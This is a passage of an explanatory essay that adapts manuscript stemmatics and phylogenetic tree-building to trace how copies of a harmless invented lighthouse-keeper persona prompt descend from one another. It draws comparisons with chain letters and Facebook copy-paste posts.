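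It isn't always so easy to tell which wording came first. The farewell in D and E could be an addition, or an original line that somebody removed from the ancestor of the other copies. It is probably an addition, because it contradicts the instruction never to say goodbye. Editors of medieval texts face the same choice. Jurczak (2026), in *Testing stemmata against the evidence*, describes a ninth-century life of the emperor Louis the Pious. Three manuscripts of the life have two passages that the others lack. Its editor judged the passages authentic, so the other branch must have omitted them. If the editor had judged them to be additions, they would have been evidence that the three manuscripts belong together.

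E has both of D's changes, the farewell and the shortened answer, and has also lost "and never say goodbye". Maas's rule for this pattern is that E descends from D. The person who made E may well have noticed the contradiction and fixed it. C doesn't descend from D because it has the full answer, and D doesn't descend from C because it has "who you are", in agreement with A and B. This gives the following tree, in which F appears twice:

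```
lost common ancestor
  ├─ lost copy X: misspells "Penhale" as "Penhake"
  │    ├─ A: loses "on Gannet Rock"
  │    └─ B: loses "once"
  │         └─ F (first three lines)
  └─ lost copy Y: drops the goat line
       ├─ C: changes "who you are" to "your name"
       └─ D: shortens the answer and adds the farewell
            ├─ E: loses "and never say goodbye"
            └─ F (last three lines)
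```

E doesn't help reconstruct the ancestor because everything in it comes from D or from whoever made E. F doesn't help either, because both of its parents survive. E and F still matter for a history of how the prompt spread, and either could be the version most people used.

Four copies are left. B, C and D have "on Gannet Rock", so it stood in the ancestor and A lost it. By the same reasoning the ancestor had "once", "who you are" and the full answer. The goat and the correct name depend on the arguments above. The result is a text that none of the six copies preserves:

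```
You are Osric Penhale, keeper of the lighthouse on Gannet Rock.
Your only company is a goat called Biscuit.
Mention her once in every reply.
Speak [slowly or plainly] and never say goodbye.
If asked who you are, answer "Penhale, of the light".
```

One word is still uncertain, because X had "slowly", Y had "plainly", and both make sense. Counting copies doesn't help. If five hundred people reposted D, "plainly" would have five hundred more copies, but all of them would have got the word from D. Maas likewise says that a hundred manuscripts descended from a single source count for no more, as evidence, than one manuscript that doesn't come from that source.

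Textual critics reconstruct the archetype, the latest common ancestor of the surviving copies, which may not be the original. Camps, Randon-Furling and Godreau (2026), in *On the transmission of texts*, simulated the copying and loss of medieval French romances and estimated that the archetype is typically one to two copying steps from the author's manuscript. Similarly, every known copy of a prompt could descend from a version its author shared after writing three private drafts.

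### When a copy has two parents

F doesn't fit into an ordinary tree. "Penhake" and the missing "once" connect it to B, while the farewell and the short answer connect it to D. In a tree, any two groups of copies that share errors must either be separate or fit one inside the other. The "Penhake" group (A, B and F) and the farewell group (D, E and F) overlap only at F, so they break this rule.

Somebody evidently made F by pasting together a piece of B and a piece of D. Everything in F's first three lines matches B, and everything in its last three matches D. The same typo might occur twice by chance, but the same typo, lost word, cut in the answer and farewell are too many matches to put down to coincidence.

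Textual critics call this contamination, and this account calls it mixing. Maas doubted that many scribes worked with two manuscripts open in front of them, which would have been very laborious. He thought that more often a reader noted another copy's wording in the margin, and the next scribe adopted some of these notes. Forum replies can work the same way when people suggest extra lines and the next poster includes a few. But combining two whole prompts takes seconds, so mixing is probably more common among prompts than among manuscripts.

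Mixing is hardest to detect when the copyist does it well. Suppose someone compared B with D, noticed that D lacked the goat, kept the correct spelling of the name, and left out the farewell because it made no sense. The result would have hardly any errors and would look like the oldest text in the family, though it was one of the latest. Chiesa explains in Roelli's handbook that a careful scribe with two sources can remove the errors that would have revealed both.

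According to Maas, gaps can help because they pass from parent to child but hardly ever spread through mixing. People consult a second copy to add or correct things, so they are unlikely to delete a good line because that copy lacks it. F fits this pattern, since it has D's farewell but not D's gap. If a mixed copy did lack the goat line, its main parent would probably be on the C and D side.

In a later edition of *Textkritik*, Maas wrote that nobody had yet found a remedy for mixing. This is about right when people have mixed many copies word by word and most of the parents are lost, and it is then better to report a few secure groups than to draw a complete tree. It is too pessimistic for a case like F, where the join is clean and both parents survive.

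### Which changes count as evidence

The other threat to the method is independent invention, where two people make the same change without copying from each other. The University of Helsinki's *Error, indicative or significant* gives two conditions for a useful error, both matters of degree: several copyists could not easily have made it separately, and a later copyist could not easily have corrected it.

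An error that people are unlikely to make twice can show that two copies sharing it are related. An error that people can't undo shows that a copy without it didn't come from a copy with it. Maas first defined the two separately in 1935, as "conjunctive" and "separative" errors, in a one-page text that Ziffer published in *Stemmatologisches* (2021). The missing goat line is both. "Penhake" is a good conjunctive error but a poor separative one, because anybody could have corrected the name from the last line of the prompt.

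Chiesa gives an example from Seneca's satire on the death of the emperor Claudius, which survives in three main manuscripts. Two of them have the meaningless "actibus" where Seneca wrote "ac talibus", which is good evidence that the two are closely related. The same two have "nimium" ("too much") in place of "mimum" ("mime"). This error is weak evidence by itself, because two scribes could easily have made it independently by misreading an unfamiliar word as a common one that looks almost the same. All three manuscripts have "fama" or "famam" for "Fabam", part of a Roman idiom that medieval scribes wouldn't have known. Chiesa takes this as a mistake in their common ancestor.

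Many weak agreements can be misleading. In the letters of Sidonius, a fifth-century bishop, Jurczak found 308 places where one manuscript differed from the printed text in the same way as a particular branch. Most were spellings, which scribes often change independently. The editor had put that manuscript in a different group because of shared gaps and the order of the letters. These are harder to reproduce by accident, so the editor may well have been right.

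*On the Reconstruction of Text Phylogeny Trees*, a paper on tracing digital documents, notes that most manuscript variants were unintentional. With prompts, many changes are deliberate, and people often have the same reasons for making them. When a company replaces a model, thousands of users may update the name in their prompts without seeing each other's edits. Applied to prompts, the two conditions give roughly this ranking:

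| Change shared by two copies | Could two people make it separately? | Could a later user undo it? | Weight as evidence of a link |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stray interface text with a detail, such as "214 likes" | Only by copying the same page at about the same time | Easily | High |
| Dropped line that leaves a dangling reference | Rarely | Not without another copy | High |
| Odd typo in an invented name | Rarely | Sometimes | High |
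| New sentence in the same arbitrary words | Rarely, if it is long enough | Easily | High |
| Same idea added in different words | Often | Easily | Low |
| Swapped model name | Very often | Easily | Low |
| Autocorrected word | Often, with the same software | Easily | Low |
| Altered emoji or curly quotation marks | Often, on the same platform | Easily | Low |

Context can raise or lower a change's place on this list. The stray word "Copy" from a button shows only that the text passed through a website with such a button, and thousands of people may have picked it up there. A count such as "214 likes" points to one page during a short period. A single curly quotation mark is almost no evidence, but two copies with the same irregular mixture of curly and straight marks probably have a common source.

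If two copies both contain "214 likes", they are almost certainly connected. If only one does, the other could still descend from it, because most people would delete such a line. Maas similarly warns that if a copyist could have guessed the right wording, its presence is no argument against descent from a faulty copy.

### Bédier's objection

In 1928 the French medievalist Joseph Bédier reported that, of 110 family trees he had collected from editions of French texts, 105 split into exactly two branches at the top. He saw nothing strange in one such tree, but he called a whole forest of them "silva portentosa", an ominous wood.

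The number of branches determines how much freedom the editor has. With three independent branches, the editor follows the wording that two of them share, but with only two, the editor may choose whichever wording seems better wherever they disagree. Bédier suspected that editors arrived at two branches for reasons of their own. As *Stemmatics, copy-text or eclecticism?* (2009) explains his charge, editors feel that their work is incomplete while any groups could still be joined, so they keep joining them until only two are left.

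The lighthouse tree has two main branches only because the "Penhake" slip puts A and B under a lost parent, X. If two people made that slip separately, A, B and Y would be three independent branches, and "slowly" would beat "plainly" by two to one. The same would follow if the slip was already in the common ancestor and whoever made Y corrected it from the last line. Whether we can tell how the original keeper spoke therefore depends on one letter in the keeper's name. Two branches still seem more likely than three, but we can't establish this from the wording, so the tree should show that fork as uncertain.

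Some replies to Bédier dispute his numbers. An earlier version of *On the Transmission of Texts* (Camps, Randon-Furling and Godreau, 2025) reports that later counts put the share of two-branched trees at 70 to 83%. But Jurczak found that 90 of the 94 trees in two large series of Latin editions had two branches, a share as high as Bédier's. Three editors drew 70 of those 94 trees, so the count may reflect their practice more than that of editors in general.

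Another reply is that lost manuscripts would produce the pattern even if editors did nothing to cause it. Missing copies hide forks here, as they did in the e-mail petitions. If scribes copied the ancestor three times, and each line has a 10% chance of leaving a surviving manuscript, about 96% of the trees that still split at that ancestor will have two branches there. If each line has a 50% chance, the figure is 75%.

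Real ancestors had varying numbers of copies, so Camps and colleagues ran simulations in which every manuscript had some chance of being copied and some chance of being lost at each step. With rates that fitted the surviving French romances, 60 to 64% of the simulated trees had two branches at the top, compared with 77% of 117 real trees (uncertainty range 65 to 86%). Loss therefore explains why two branches are the most common result, but it probably doesn't fully explain how common they are.

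Jurczak suggests that the method itself produces some of the remaining two-branched trees. If a scribe's manuscript had three independent copies, two of them will sooner or later agree by accident, or because only the third changed the text. An editor who treats that agreement as a shared error will group the two and turn a three-way split into a two-way one. This becomes more likely as the text gets longer. When Jurczak grouped simulated traditions this way, accepting groups that shared as few as two to five changes, the share of two-branched trees matched the share among editors' trees. That real editors worked this way is plausible but remains a hypothesis.

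Jurczak also checked whether editors' own lists of variants supported the top split they had drawn. The variants supported the split in four of fourteen Latin texts, contradicted it in four and left it undecided in six. The editors' divisions still did much better than random divisions of the same manuscripts, mainly because the editors had identified the smaller groups correctly. This suggests that the lower branches of a tree are more trustworthy than the top, and the same applies to prompts. Where a top split depends on one typo or one swapped model name, it is safer to draw three branches and leave the question open.

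Another limit is that shared wordings can show which manuscripts belong together, but placing their ancestor in the tree requires judging which wordings are original. The poem that started the dispute, the *Lai de l'Ombre*, is an example. It survives in seven manuscripts, which Bédier first sorted into two families. His teacher Gaston Paris preferred three, and the Benedictine editor Henri Quentin proposed a different three. Jurczak found that the shared wordings support a single arrangement of the manuscripts, and that Bédier's and Quentin's trees both match it, apart from an extra parent that Quentin gave one manuscript. The two trees differ in where they put the ancestor. Paris's tree doesn't fit the arrangement, because it groups a pair of manuscripts that share 13 changes and separates a pair that share 41.

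### What dates add

Dates can help to find the top of the family tree. A copy must be younger than its source, so Maas could use the age of a manuscript's handwriting to rule out some possible parents. Prompts usually have much better dates than manuscripts, since a forum post is often dated to the minute.

Dates can also help show when a lost ancestor was written. It must be older than the earliest datable change in any of its branches, and younger than the latest datable feature it contained. If the slip "Penhake" arose in X, and an archive saved a copy containing it on 3 June, the common ancestor existed before then. If every branch of a prompt mentions GPT-4o, the ancestor probably dates from after that model's release in May 2024. This second limit is weaker, because users in each branch could have updated an older model name separately.

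Suppose the six lighthouse posts have these dates:

| Copy | Date shown |
| --- | --- |
| E | 1 June |
| B | 3 June |
| D | 5 June |
| A | 6 June |
| C | 8 June |
| F | 9 June |

F comes after both B and D, as expected. E is the earliest post, but it can't be the original, because it already asks the model to mention "her", which refers to the goat. Anyone who relied on dates alone would wrongly conclude that the farewell was part of the first version and that the goat was added later.

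There are two likely explanations. The owner of E may have posted something else on 1 June and replaced it later, while the site kept the original date. Or D's wording may have circulated privately before anyone posted it on 5 June, so E could be four days older than the surviving copy of its parent. An "edited" mark on E would support the first explanation, and an archived page from 2 June with E's present wording would rule it out.

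Late copies can also preserve early wording. C appeared three days after D, but it has the full answer, "Penhale, of the light", which D had already lost. Chiesa notes that a recent manuscript may be a direct copy of the lost ancestor, while an older one may be several copying steps away from it. This can happen with prompts when somebody finds an old text in their notes and posts it months later.

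## Computing a family tree, from chain letters to prompts

One person can sort six lighthouse prompts by hand, but a popular prompt may have hundreds of copies. There are 105 ways to connect six copies if every fork has two branches, before deciding which end of the tree is the oldest. For ten copies there are about two million ways, and for twenty there are more than 200 billion billion. No computer can check that many trees, so programs rely on shortcuts. Most of these programs come from biology, where researchers use them to work out how species are related.

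### Thirty-three chain letters

Bennett, Li and Ma (2003), in *Chain Letters & Evolutionary Histories*, tried this approach on 33 versions of a chain letter collected on paper between 1980 and 1995. The letter promised good luck to people who passed it on and misfortune to those who didn't. Each was about 2,000 characters long, and together they had 15 titles and 25 names for the supposed author. Nearly all were faded photocopies of typed pages, so Bennett and colleagues suspected that people photocopied a letter until it was barely legible, and then someone retyped it and made several changes at once. Prompts probably change in similar bursts, with many exact copies between edits.

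They first tried a standard method from genetics, which lines up the matching passages of all the texts and measures how well each pair matches. Two letters had their sentences in a different order, which caused errors because the program can only match passages that come in the same order. After they removed those two, the program grouped three other letters that seemed to have little in common except being short. Short texts have fewer places to differ, so simply counting differences makes them look alike. Prompts would cause both problems because people reorder and cut instructions.

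Their solution was to measure shared information with a compression program. Such programs shrink a file by finding repetition. If two letters have most of their text in common, a file containing both will compress to little more than the size of one. Moving a sentence hardly matters, because the program can find the repeated text wherever it is. Their measure of relatedness is:

```
relatedness = (size of x + size of y - joint size) / joint size
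```

All the sizes are after compression. The result ranges from 0 for unrelated texts to 1 for identical ones. Later studies of texts, including *On the Reconstruction of Text Phylogeny Trees*, use a similar formula called the normalised compression distance, in which 0 means identical and unrelated texts score about 1:

```
distance = (joint size - smaller size) / larger size
```

Suppose two prompts compress to 700 and 650 bytes. The joint size depends on how much they share:

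| | Joint size | Relatedness | Compression distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Near-copies | 800 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Almost unrelated | 1,300 | 0.04 | 0.93 |

The distance between the near-copies is (800 − 650) / 700. The measure works better for long files than for seeds, because a text of two dozen words has hardly any repetition, and the bookkeeping data that a compressor adds to every file can outweigh the differences between copies.

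Bennett and colleagues used a compressor designed for DNA to calculate the relatedness of all 528 pairs of letters, then passed the results to tree-building software. The only important step they did by hand was choosing the tree's starting point, which they put near a letter called L15 because it had one of the earliest dates.

The finished tree nearly always grouped letters that shared a distinctive feature. St Jude and a sum of $470,000, for instance, appear in only one branch. Another sum supports the order of the branches. A man called Welch receives $775,000 in the oldest group, $7,755,000 in letters with a title about love, and $7,755 in nearly all those with a title about kissing. The tree puts the "love" letters before the "kiss" letters, which requires one person to add a 5 and another to drop three zeros. The reverse order would require one person to drop the zeros and another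 to put them back.

The sums aren't fully independent evidence because they were part of the text that the program compressed, but they are only a few characters out of 2,000 and are unlikely to have determined the tree. The dates add a little more evidence. Of the fourteen dated letters, the two oldest, L4 and L15, are both in the group nearest the root. L15's position counts for little because the root was deliberately placed beside it, but L4 wasn't used to place the root.

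One letter, L28, has features from two parts of the tree. It belongs to the St Jude branch, where the other letters have $470,000 or $470, but it has $70,000. It also has "Gen. Welch", which otherwise appears only in the oldest letters. Bennett and colleagues concluded that somebody wrote L28, or possibly its neighbour L21, with two different letters in front of them.

### Distances between the six lighthouse prompts

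The six lighthouse prompts are short enough to show how a program gets from distances to a tree. Adamic and colleagues compared Facebook posts by the number of characters added or deleted, but counting words keeps the numbers small here. B has "on Gannet Rock", which A lacks, and A has "once", which B lacks, so they are four words apart. A replaced word counts as two, one deleted and one added. The full set of distances is:

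| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 4 | 20 | 24 | 28 | 15 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 18 | 22 | 26 | 11 |
| C | 20 | 18 | 0 | 14 | 18 | 25 |
| D | 24 | 22 | 14 | 0 | 4 | 11 |
| E | 28 | 26 | 18 | 4 | 0 | 15 |
| F | 15 | 11 | 25 | 11 | 15 | 0 |
| Total | 91 | 81 | 95 | 75 | 91 | 77 |

It might seem natural to join the closest pair first, but this can go wrong when one copy has changed much more than the rest. Such a copy is far from everything, including its own siblings, so its less altered relatives would pair up without it. Neighbour joining, one of the most widely used methods, corrects for this by subtracting each copy's total distance from all the others. With six copies, the score for a pair is:

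```
4 x distance - total for first copy - total for second copy
```

The 4 is the number of copies minus two. A and B score 4 × 4 − 91 − 81 = −156, and D and E score 4 × 4 − 75 − 91 = −150. No other pair scores below −114. The program picks the pair with the lowest score, so it joins A and B to a new point, which corresponds to the lost copy X in the tree made by hand. It also estimates that A is 3.25 words from that point and B is 0.75. These estimates are close to the tree made by hand, where A had lost three words since X and B had lost one. Without F, they would be exactly 3 and 1.

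The program then replaces A and B with the new point, recalculates the distances and repeats. It next adds F to the pair, and finally puts D with E, leaving C in between. Everything except F is where it should be. Its errors show that F came from both B and D, and the table contains a hint of this, since F is exactly 11 words from each. The tree shows F only as a relative of A and B.

The choice of distance measure also matters. In *Computational stemmatology*, a June talk about reconstructing the history of the Hebrew Bible, Rey and Robert-Hayek (2026) compared a sentence about a lion with versions about a tiger and a bison. A tired copyist might change "lion" to "bison", which is closer in spelling, while a deliberate editor might change it to "tiger", which is closer in meaning. Rey and Robert-Hayek propose combining spelling, meaning and the probability of each kind of change in a single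 distance. That would be useful for prompts, which contain both slips and deliberate edits, but somebody would first have to estimate how common each kind is.

### Counting changes, finding the root and testing the branches

Parsimony uses the individual changes, rather than one number for each pair of copies, to find the tree that requires the fewest changes. Copies A to E differ in nine places. A tree that groups A with B and D with E, with C between the two pairs, needs only one change at each place, for a total of nine. Any other tree needs at least two more.

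Only five of the nine places help to choose between trees. In each of the other four, only one copy differs from the rest, as C does with "your name", and this adds one change to every possible tree. Adding F raises the minimum number of changes from nine to twelve, and several trees reach that minimum. One puts F beside B, and another puts it beside D and E.

Ordinary parsimony counts a swapped model name the same as a strange typo in an invented name, but a researcher can give the typo more weight. Other methods assign a probability to each kind of change and look for the tree that makes the surviving copies most probable. This is a sensible way to include what is known about how people edit prompts, but unrealistic probabilities can produce a wrong tree with a high confidence score. All these methods require someone to line up the copies first, which is difficult when people have moved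 whole sentences.

Neither neighbour joining nor parsimony shows which end of the tree is oldest, since both count a change from "Penhale" to "Penhake" the same as the reverse. A researcher still has to find the root from dates or dangling references, as in the tree made by hand. One shortcut is to place the root halfway along the longest path between two copies. Without F, the longest path runs 28 words from A to E, and its midpoint falls on the correct branch, which separates A and B from the rest. This works here because both sides have changed by similar amounts. It could easily fail if one enthusiast had revised a prompt twenty times while everybody else pasted it unchanged.

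A program will always return a tree, even from poor evidence, so it's important to check how much each branch depends on a few places in the text. The usual check is the bootstrap. The program draws places at random from the original list, allowing repeats, to make a new list of the same length. Some places appear more than once and others not at all. The program builds a tree from the new list, repeats the process perhaps a thousand times, and reports how often each group appears.

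For A to E, the result is easy to calculate because no two places conflict. Nine draws from nine places will miss any particular place about 35% of the time, so a group supported by one change will appear in about 65% of the trees. The group of D and E, supported by two changes, will appear in about 90%, and the split between A and B and the others, supported by three, will appear in about 97%.

These percentages assume that the changes happened independently, which isn't always true. In the chain letters, a general "lost his life" in the older versions and "lost his wife" in the later ones. Further on, "before his death" became "before her death", probably so that the letter would still make sense after the first change. A bootstrap would count these as two pieces of evidence. The person who made D may similarly have shortened the answer and added the farewell in one sitting. The 90% also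 doesn't indicate the direction of change, and a group can score well because its members kept the original wording while the other versions shared a change.

### Copies with two parents

The distances between copies can show that they don't fit a tree. Four copies can be divided into two pairs in three ways, and each way gives a sum of the distances within the pairs. If the copies fit a tree perfectly, the two largest sums are equal.

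| Four copies | Three sums | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C, D | 18, 42, 42 | 0 |
| B, C, D, F | 25, 29, 47 | 0.82 |

The score is the gap between the two largest sums, divided by the gap between the largest and the smallest. It ranges from 0, for a perfect tree, to 1. F clearly causes the problem here. *Spanner* (2026) compares the internal numbers of language models to work out which model came from which. Its four-point scores average 0.032 within documented families of models and 0.266 across families. A similar average for a family of prompts would quickly show whether it makes sense to draw a tree.

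If it doesn't, a network may be better. In the lighthouse prompts, the goat line and the misspelt name separate A, B and F from C, D and E by ten words. The shortened answer and the farewell separate D, E and F from A, B and C by nine. No tree can show both divisions, but a program called NeighborNet can draw them as a box with sides of length ten and nine. A and B are at one corner, F is at the next, then D and E, then C.

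The box shows a conflict, but from the box alone, C could equally well be the mixture. Only F has errors from both sides, so F is the mixture. For longer prompts, comparing a tree made from the first half of the text with one made from the second can help. A copy that moves from one branch to another, as F would, probably has two parents.

Some programs search directly for diagrams in which a copy can have two parents. They are very slow, and their results become unreliable beyond 20 or 30 copies. One of them also assumes that a mixed copy takes each word independently from either parent, but people who combine prompts usually paste whole blocks.

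*Phylogenetics of chain letters?* (2019), a post on a blog about phylogenetic networks, uses NeighborNet to criticise the chain-letter tree. It argues that compression has no model of how texts change, so its measure of similarity also includes wording that two letters merely kept from the original. The scores used to collect a family of prompts include such wording too.

This criticism of compression is fair, but it doesn't rule out every distance-based method. The word counts for A to E also include shared original wording, yet neighbour joining recovers their tree exactly, because each distance equals the number of words that changed between the two copies. The real weakness of the 2003 method is that nobody knows how closely compressed size follows the number of changes.

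The blog's network of the 33 letters isn't very tree-like. Most letters have a long branch of their own, and several, including L2 and L13, have no clear place, but a few groups are well defined. Bennett and colleagues called their tree almost "perfect", but they meant that letters with the same characteristic were always grouped together, which can be true even if the network is messy. It seems reasonable to trust groups that share a distinctive change, like the St Jude letters, and to treat the order of the remaining letters as a guess.

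### A simpler rule for dated posts

When most copies survive and have reliable dates, an easier method is to make each post's parent the earlier post with the closest wording. If two are equally close, the more recent one becomes the parent.

Adamic and colleagues applied this rule to thousands of texts that people had copied and pasted on Facebook, in more than 460 million posts. They considered only earlier posts by the same person or that person's friends, which kept the number of possible parents small. Some posts had no visible source, so the result was a set of separate trees. Someone may have deleted the source, or the text may have come from a page that wasn't a friend's. They found that 11% of the copies of one popular text about health care introduced a change.

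The rule works much less well on the lighthouse prompts:

| Copy | Date shown | Parent by the rule | Words apart | Place in the tree made by hand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| E | 1 June | none | | Child of D |
| B | 3 June | E | 26 | Child of a lost copy |
| D | 5 June | E | 4 | Parent of E |
| A | 6 June | B | 4 | Sibling of B |
| C | 8 June | D | 14 | Sibling of D |
| F | 9 June | D | 11 | Child of both B and D |

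F is the only copy that gets a true parent, and the rule finds only one of its two. B and D are both 11 words away from F, and the rule picks D because it is more recent. The false date on E reverses its link with D. The rule attaches A and C to their siblings because their parents are missing and it can't add lost copies to the tree. The link from E to B is the least believable, since B has only 40 words and is 26 words away from E, its supposed parent. A maximum distance would remove that link and leave B as the start of a second tree, which better reflects the evidence.

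Because the rule always picks the closest text, it tends to underestimate how much people change what they copy. If someone edited a distant version and happened to arrive at wording close to a friend's post, the rule would record a small change or none, so Adamic and colleagues called their estimate conservative. Missing copies make the rule overestimate change, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. The rule suits the saved versions of an agent's persona file or a forum archived daily. With a few copies gathered from five platforms, it mostly shows which texts resemble each other.

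### Tests in which the true tree is known

There is usually no way to check a family tree of real manuscripts. *Svipdagsmál*, an Old Norse narrative, is a partial exception, because the scribes left some record of what they copied. According to *Phylomemetics*, a 2011 overview of evolutionary methods outside biology, a parsimony tree of its manuscripts agreed very well with the tree scholars had drawn using those records and conventional methods. A network of part of Chaucer's *Canterbury Tales* also agreed well with conventional work. These cases are encouraging, but agreement between two trees doesn't prove that either is right, and in 2025 Camps and colleagues still described the results of such methods on texts as debated.

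A better test is to have people copy a text and record who copied from whom. The largest such collection in Merivuori and Roos's *Some Observations on the Applicability of Normalized Compression Distance to Stemmatology* is Heinrichi, with 67 handmade copies of an old Finnish poem. The tree-building programs received only 37 of them, some with large parts removed, and a few copies had more than one parent. The score compares the finished tree with the true one, three copies at a time, on which of two copies is closer to the third. Random guessing scores about 50%.

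On a scale where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect, compression distance scored 53%. Neighbour joining scored about 68% with three outlying copies left out, and the best method known when Merivuori and Roos wrote scored 76%, about halfway between chance and perfect.

Merivuori and Roos traced much of the failure of compression to missing text. Suppose a full prompt has 1,000 words. Two copies lack the same 200 words, and each also lacks a different 100. If the wording is otherwise the same, the compression distance between the two copies is about 0.14, while each is 0.30 from the full text. The copies therefore look closely related even if they came from different branches. When the researchers filled the gaps with words taken at random from the same position in other copies, the score rose to 61%.

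The same could easily happen with prompts. If a website cuts off every post at the same length, copies from different branches will lose the same ending and seem related. When building a tree, marking the missing text as unknown is better than treating it as a deliberate deletion.

The results look much better for digital texts when no copies are missing. *On the Reconstruction of Text Phylogeny Trees* used news articles that a program had altered step by step, replacing words with synonyms, adding typos, and inserting or removing sentences. Each tree had between 10 and 50 documents. Even when the edits at each step equaled half the article's length, the best distance measure found 94 to 98% of the links between parent and child, ignoring direction. On real Wikipedia revision histories, it found about 88%.

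Finding the original was much harder. The basic method chose the document with the smallest total distance to the others, measured along the tree. It was right about 30% of the time for the altered articles and less than 1% of the time for Wikipedia. Most of the shorter Wikipedia histories were a single line of revisions, so the original was at one end, while the method picks a document near the middle. For the largest trees of altered articles, the original was the chosen document or one directly next to it 78% of the time, so the method is still useful for narrowing 50 candidates to about seven.

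Training a program to recognise originals raised the success rate to at least 96% for the altered articles, but this is weak evidence of how well it can trace texts. People had written the originals and a program had made all the later changes, so the task only required finding the document without machine edits. On Wikipedia, where people had written everything, the best version found the original in 46 to 55% of trees with up to 50 documents. We should expect results closer to the Wikipedia ones for prompts, since either a person or a model may have written the first version.

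Nobody seems to have run a test like this on persona-inducing prompts, though it wouldn't be hard. Rey and Robert-Hayek's tool StemmaBench takes any text and generates an artificial family of copies. The user sets how many copies each parent has and how often a copyist misspells, omits, repeats or replaces words. A researcher could feed it an invented prompt, hide most of the copies and see which methods recover the tree. The main shortcoming is that the simulated copyists make random changes, whereas many edits to prompts are deliberate.

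### Why a short seed rarely has a reliable tree

Here is an invented seed of 24 words:

```
You are Osric Penhale, keeper of the lighthouse on Gannet Rock.
Speak plainly, mention your goat once in every reply, and never say goodbye.
```

Suppose somebody finds ten copies of it, all worded differently. A fully branching tree of ten copies has seven internal branches, which connect groups of copies. Each internal branch needs about three independent changes to get bootstrap support of around 95%, so the tree needs about 21, plus any changes unique to single copies. With only 24 words, nearly every word would have to change somewhere in the tree, and by then it would be hard to tell that the copies belonged together.

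The chain letters had about 350 words each. If every word has a 1% chance of changing each time somebody edits or retypes the text, the two lengths compare as follows:

| | 24-word seed | 350-word letter or file |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average number of changes per edit | 0.24 | 3.5 |
| Chance of at least one change | 21% | 97% |
| Chance of three or more changes | about 1 in 600 | 68% |

The 1% is only for illustration, and a deliberate editor may replace half a seed at once. That would put many changes on one branch, but not on the other six. A short text also makes coincidences more likely, because there are so few words to alter. Two people may well both change "plainly" to "briefly", and one such coincidence can outweigh the only real evidence for a branch.

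A seed can still be useful if it has a very odd detail. If three of the ten copies have "Gannet Sock", they very probably form a group. A diagram limited to what the evidence supports would show that group and attach the other seven copies directly to the centre. Spores are much better for building full trees because they are longer, but people publish few of them.

This may partly explain why there seems to be no published family tree of persona-inducing prompts. Even Shen and colleagues, who grouped jailbreaks into families and dated them, did not work out which prompt came from which.

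Perhaps the nearest thing to a family tree of prompts is in *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of AI agents that leave written artifacts for each other in a simulated world. A model called the AI Anthropologist picked the likely ancestors of each artifact from a list of earlier ones and gave each link a confidence score. It had access to what the agent had read, remembered and reasoned when it wrote the text, which isn't available to anyone collecting prompts from a forum. It also looked for "conceptual ancestors", so a link could mean that one text inspired another without being copied.

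In another simulation, *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), each new agent inherits an altered prompt from an existing one, so the researchers could follow every line of descent from its founder without having to infer it. In one version of the experiment, an average of 93% of the final agents descended from the same founder, so someone who collected only the final prompts would see almost nothing of the other founding lines. Records like these would make a good test for tree-building programs, because the true tree is known and the copying is realistic for software agents.

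Many persona prompts may also lack a clear family tree. *Persona Parasitology* points out that these patterns can mix freely, which could make their lines of descent less coherent than those of biological parasites. The paper still guesses that mixing will be limited, partly because a strong sense of identity seems to help a persona spread and would be hard to combine with another. Four-point scores for a well-collected family of spores could test this. Scores near zero would mean that people mostly copy from one source at a time, while high scores would suggest mixing, or many people making the same changes independently.

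## Which variants persist, and how to tell advantage from luck

A family tree shows which wording came from which, but not why one variant has a thousand copies and its sibling has three. People may prefer the first, or it may have appeared earlier or in front of a larger audience. The best data for telling these explanations apart are the 460 million Facebook posts that Adamic and colleagues studied, because they could see nearly all the copies.

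### Copying and pasting on Facebook

Between 2009 and 2011, Facebook users had no button for reposting someone else's text, so they passed on a status update by pasting it into their own, and they could edit it before posting. Researchers identified 4,087 texts that spread this way. Nearly all included an instruction such as "copy and paste" or "repost".

The text they examined most closely began "No one should die because they cannot afford health care" and asked readers to post it for the rest of the day. One early wording had over 470,000 copies. Another, with "thinks that" added at the start to follow on from the poster's name, had 60,000. The mutation rate was 0.11, so 89% of copies were exact. Some people changed "the rest of the day" to "the next 24 hours", and whole branches of the family tree inherited this change.

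Changes were most common at the start and end of a text. On average, 70% of a text's other variants kept a given run of four words from the middle of the most popular wording, while 59% kept the first four words and 50% kept the last four. People may have missed the start or end when selecting the text, and pasting leaves the cursor at the end, where it's easy to add something. Two copies of a prompt that both lack the last line may therefore have lost it separately, so a missing last line is weaker evidence that the copies are related than a line missing from the middle.

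A text made by pasting two others together can become a successful variant, even when the originals are years old. Somebody combined an anti-bullying message, one version of which had over 300,000 copies, with a message about a sick child, and more than 10,000 people copied the result exactly. Two chain letters that had both been on Facebook since 2009 merged only in October 2011, and some people who copied the combination tried to fix the clumsy join.

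The health care text also changed to suit people who would never have posted the original. The researchers took political leanings from users' profiles, on a scale from −2 (very liberal) to +2 (very conservative), and averaged them for each version:

| "No one should..." | Average leaning of those who posted it |
| --- | --- |
| die because they cannot afford health care | −0.87 |
| die because of zombies if they cannot afford a shotgun | −0.30 |
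| be without a beer because they cannot afford one | 0.22 |
| die because the government is involved with health care | 0.88 |

Only about 7% of active American users had given an affiliation that the researchers could place on the scale, but the differences are large and in the expected order. No version spread best in every group. Someone who counted copies only among liberals would have judged the last version a failure. A researcher who judges variants of a persona prompt by their popularity on one forum could make the same mistake.

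Of the people who posted a version that wasn't about health care, 93% had a friend who had posted one that was. Adamic and colleagues suggest that seeing the original made people more receptive to the parodies. This is plausible, but the original was so common that many people who never posted a parody must also have had a friend who posted it.

Variants containing certain phrases were copied more often. For each four-word phrase, the researchers divided the average number of copies of variants that contained it by the average for variants of the same text that didn't. The ratio was 2.84 for "paste if you agree", which appeared in 25 texts, 2.85 for "see how many people", and 1.99 for "status for at least". Some variants claimed that most readers won't copy the text but a better sort of person will. These had 10.98 copies on average, compared with 7.05 overall. In 102 of the 144 texts with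 that claim, the person who introduced it had already used it in another text or had a friend who had. Successful phrases seem to move between unrelated texts, which is another reason to ignore stock phrases when linking prompts.

Mistakes made variants spread less. Those that had picked up stray words from Facebook's buttons had about a quarter as many copies as those without them. Slightly shorter variants did a little better than long ones, except where shortening had removed part of the message.

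### What luck alone would produce

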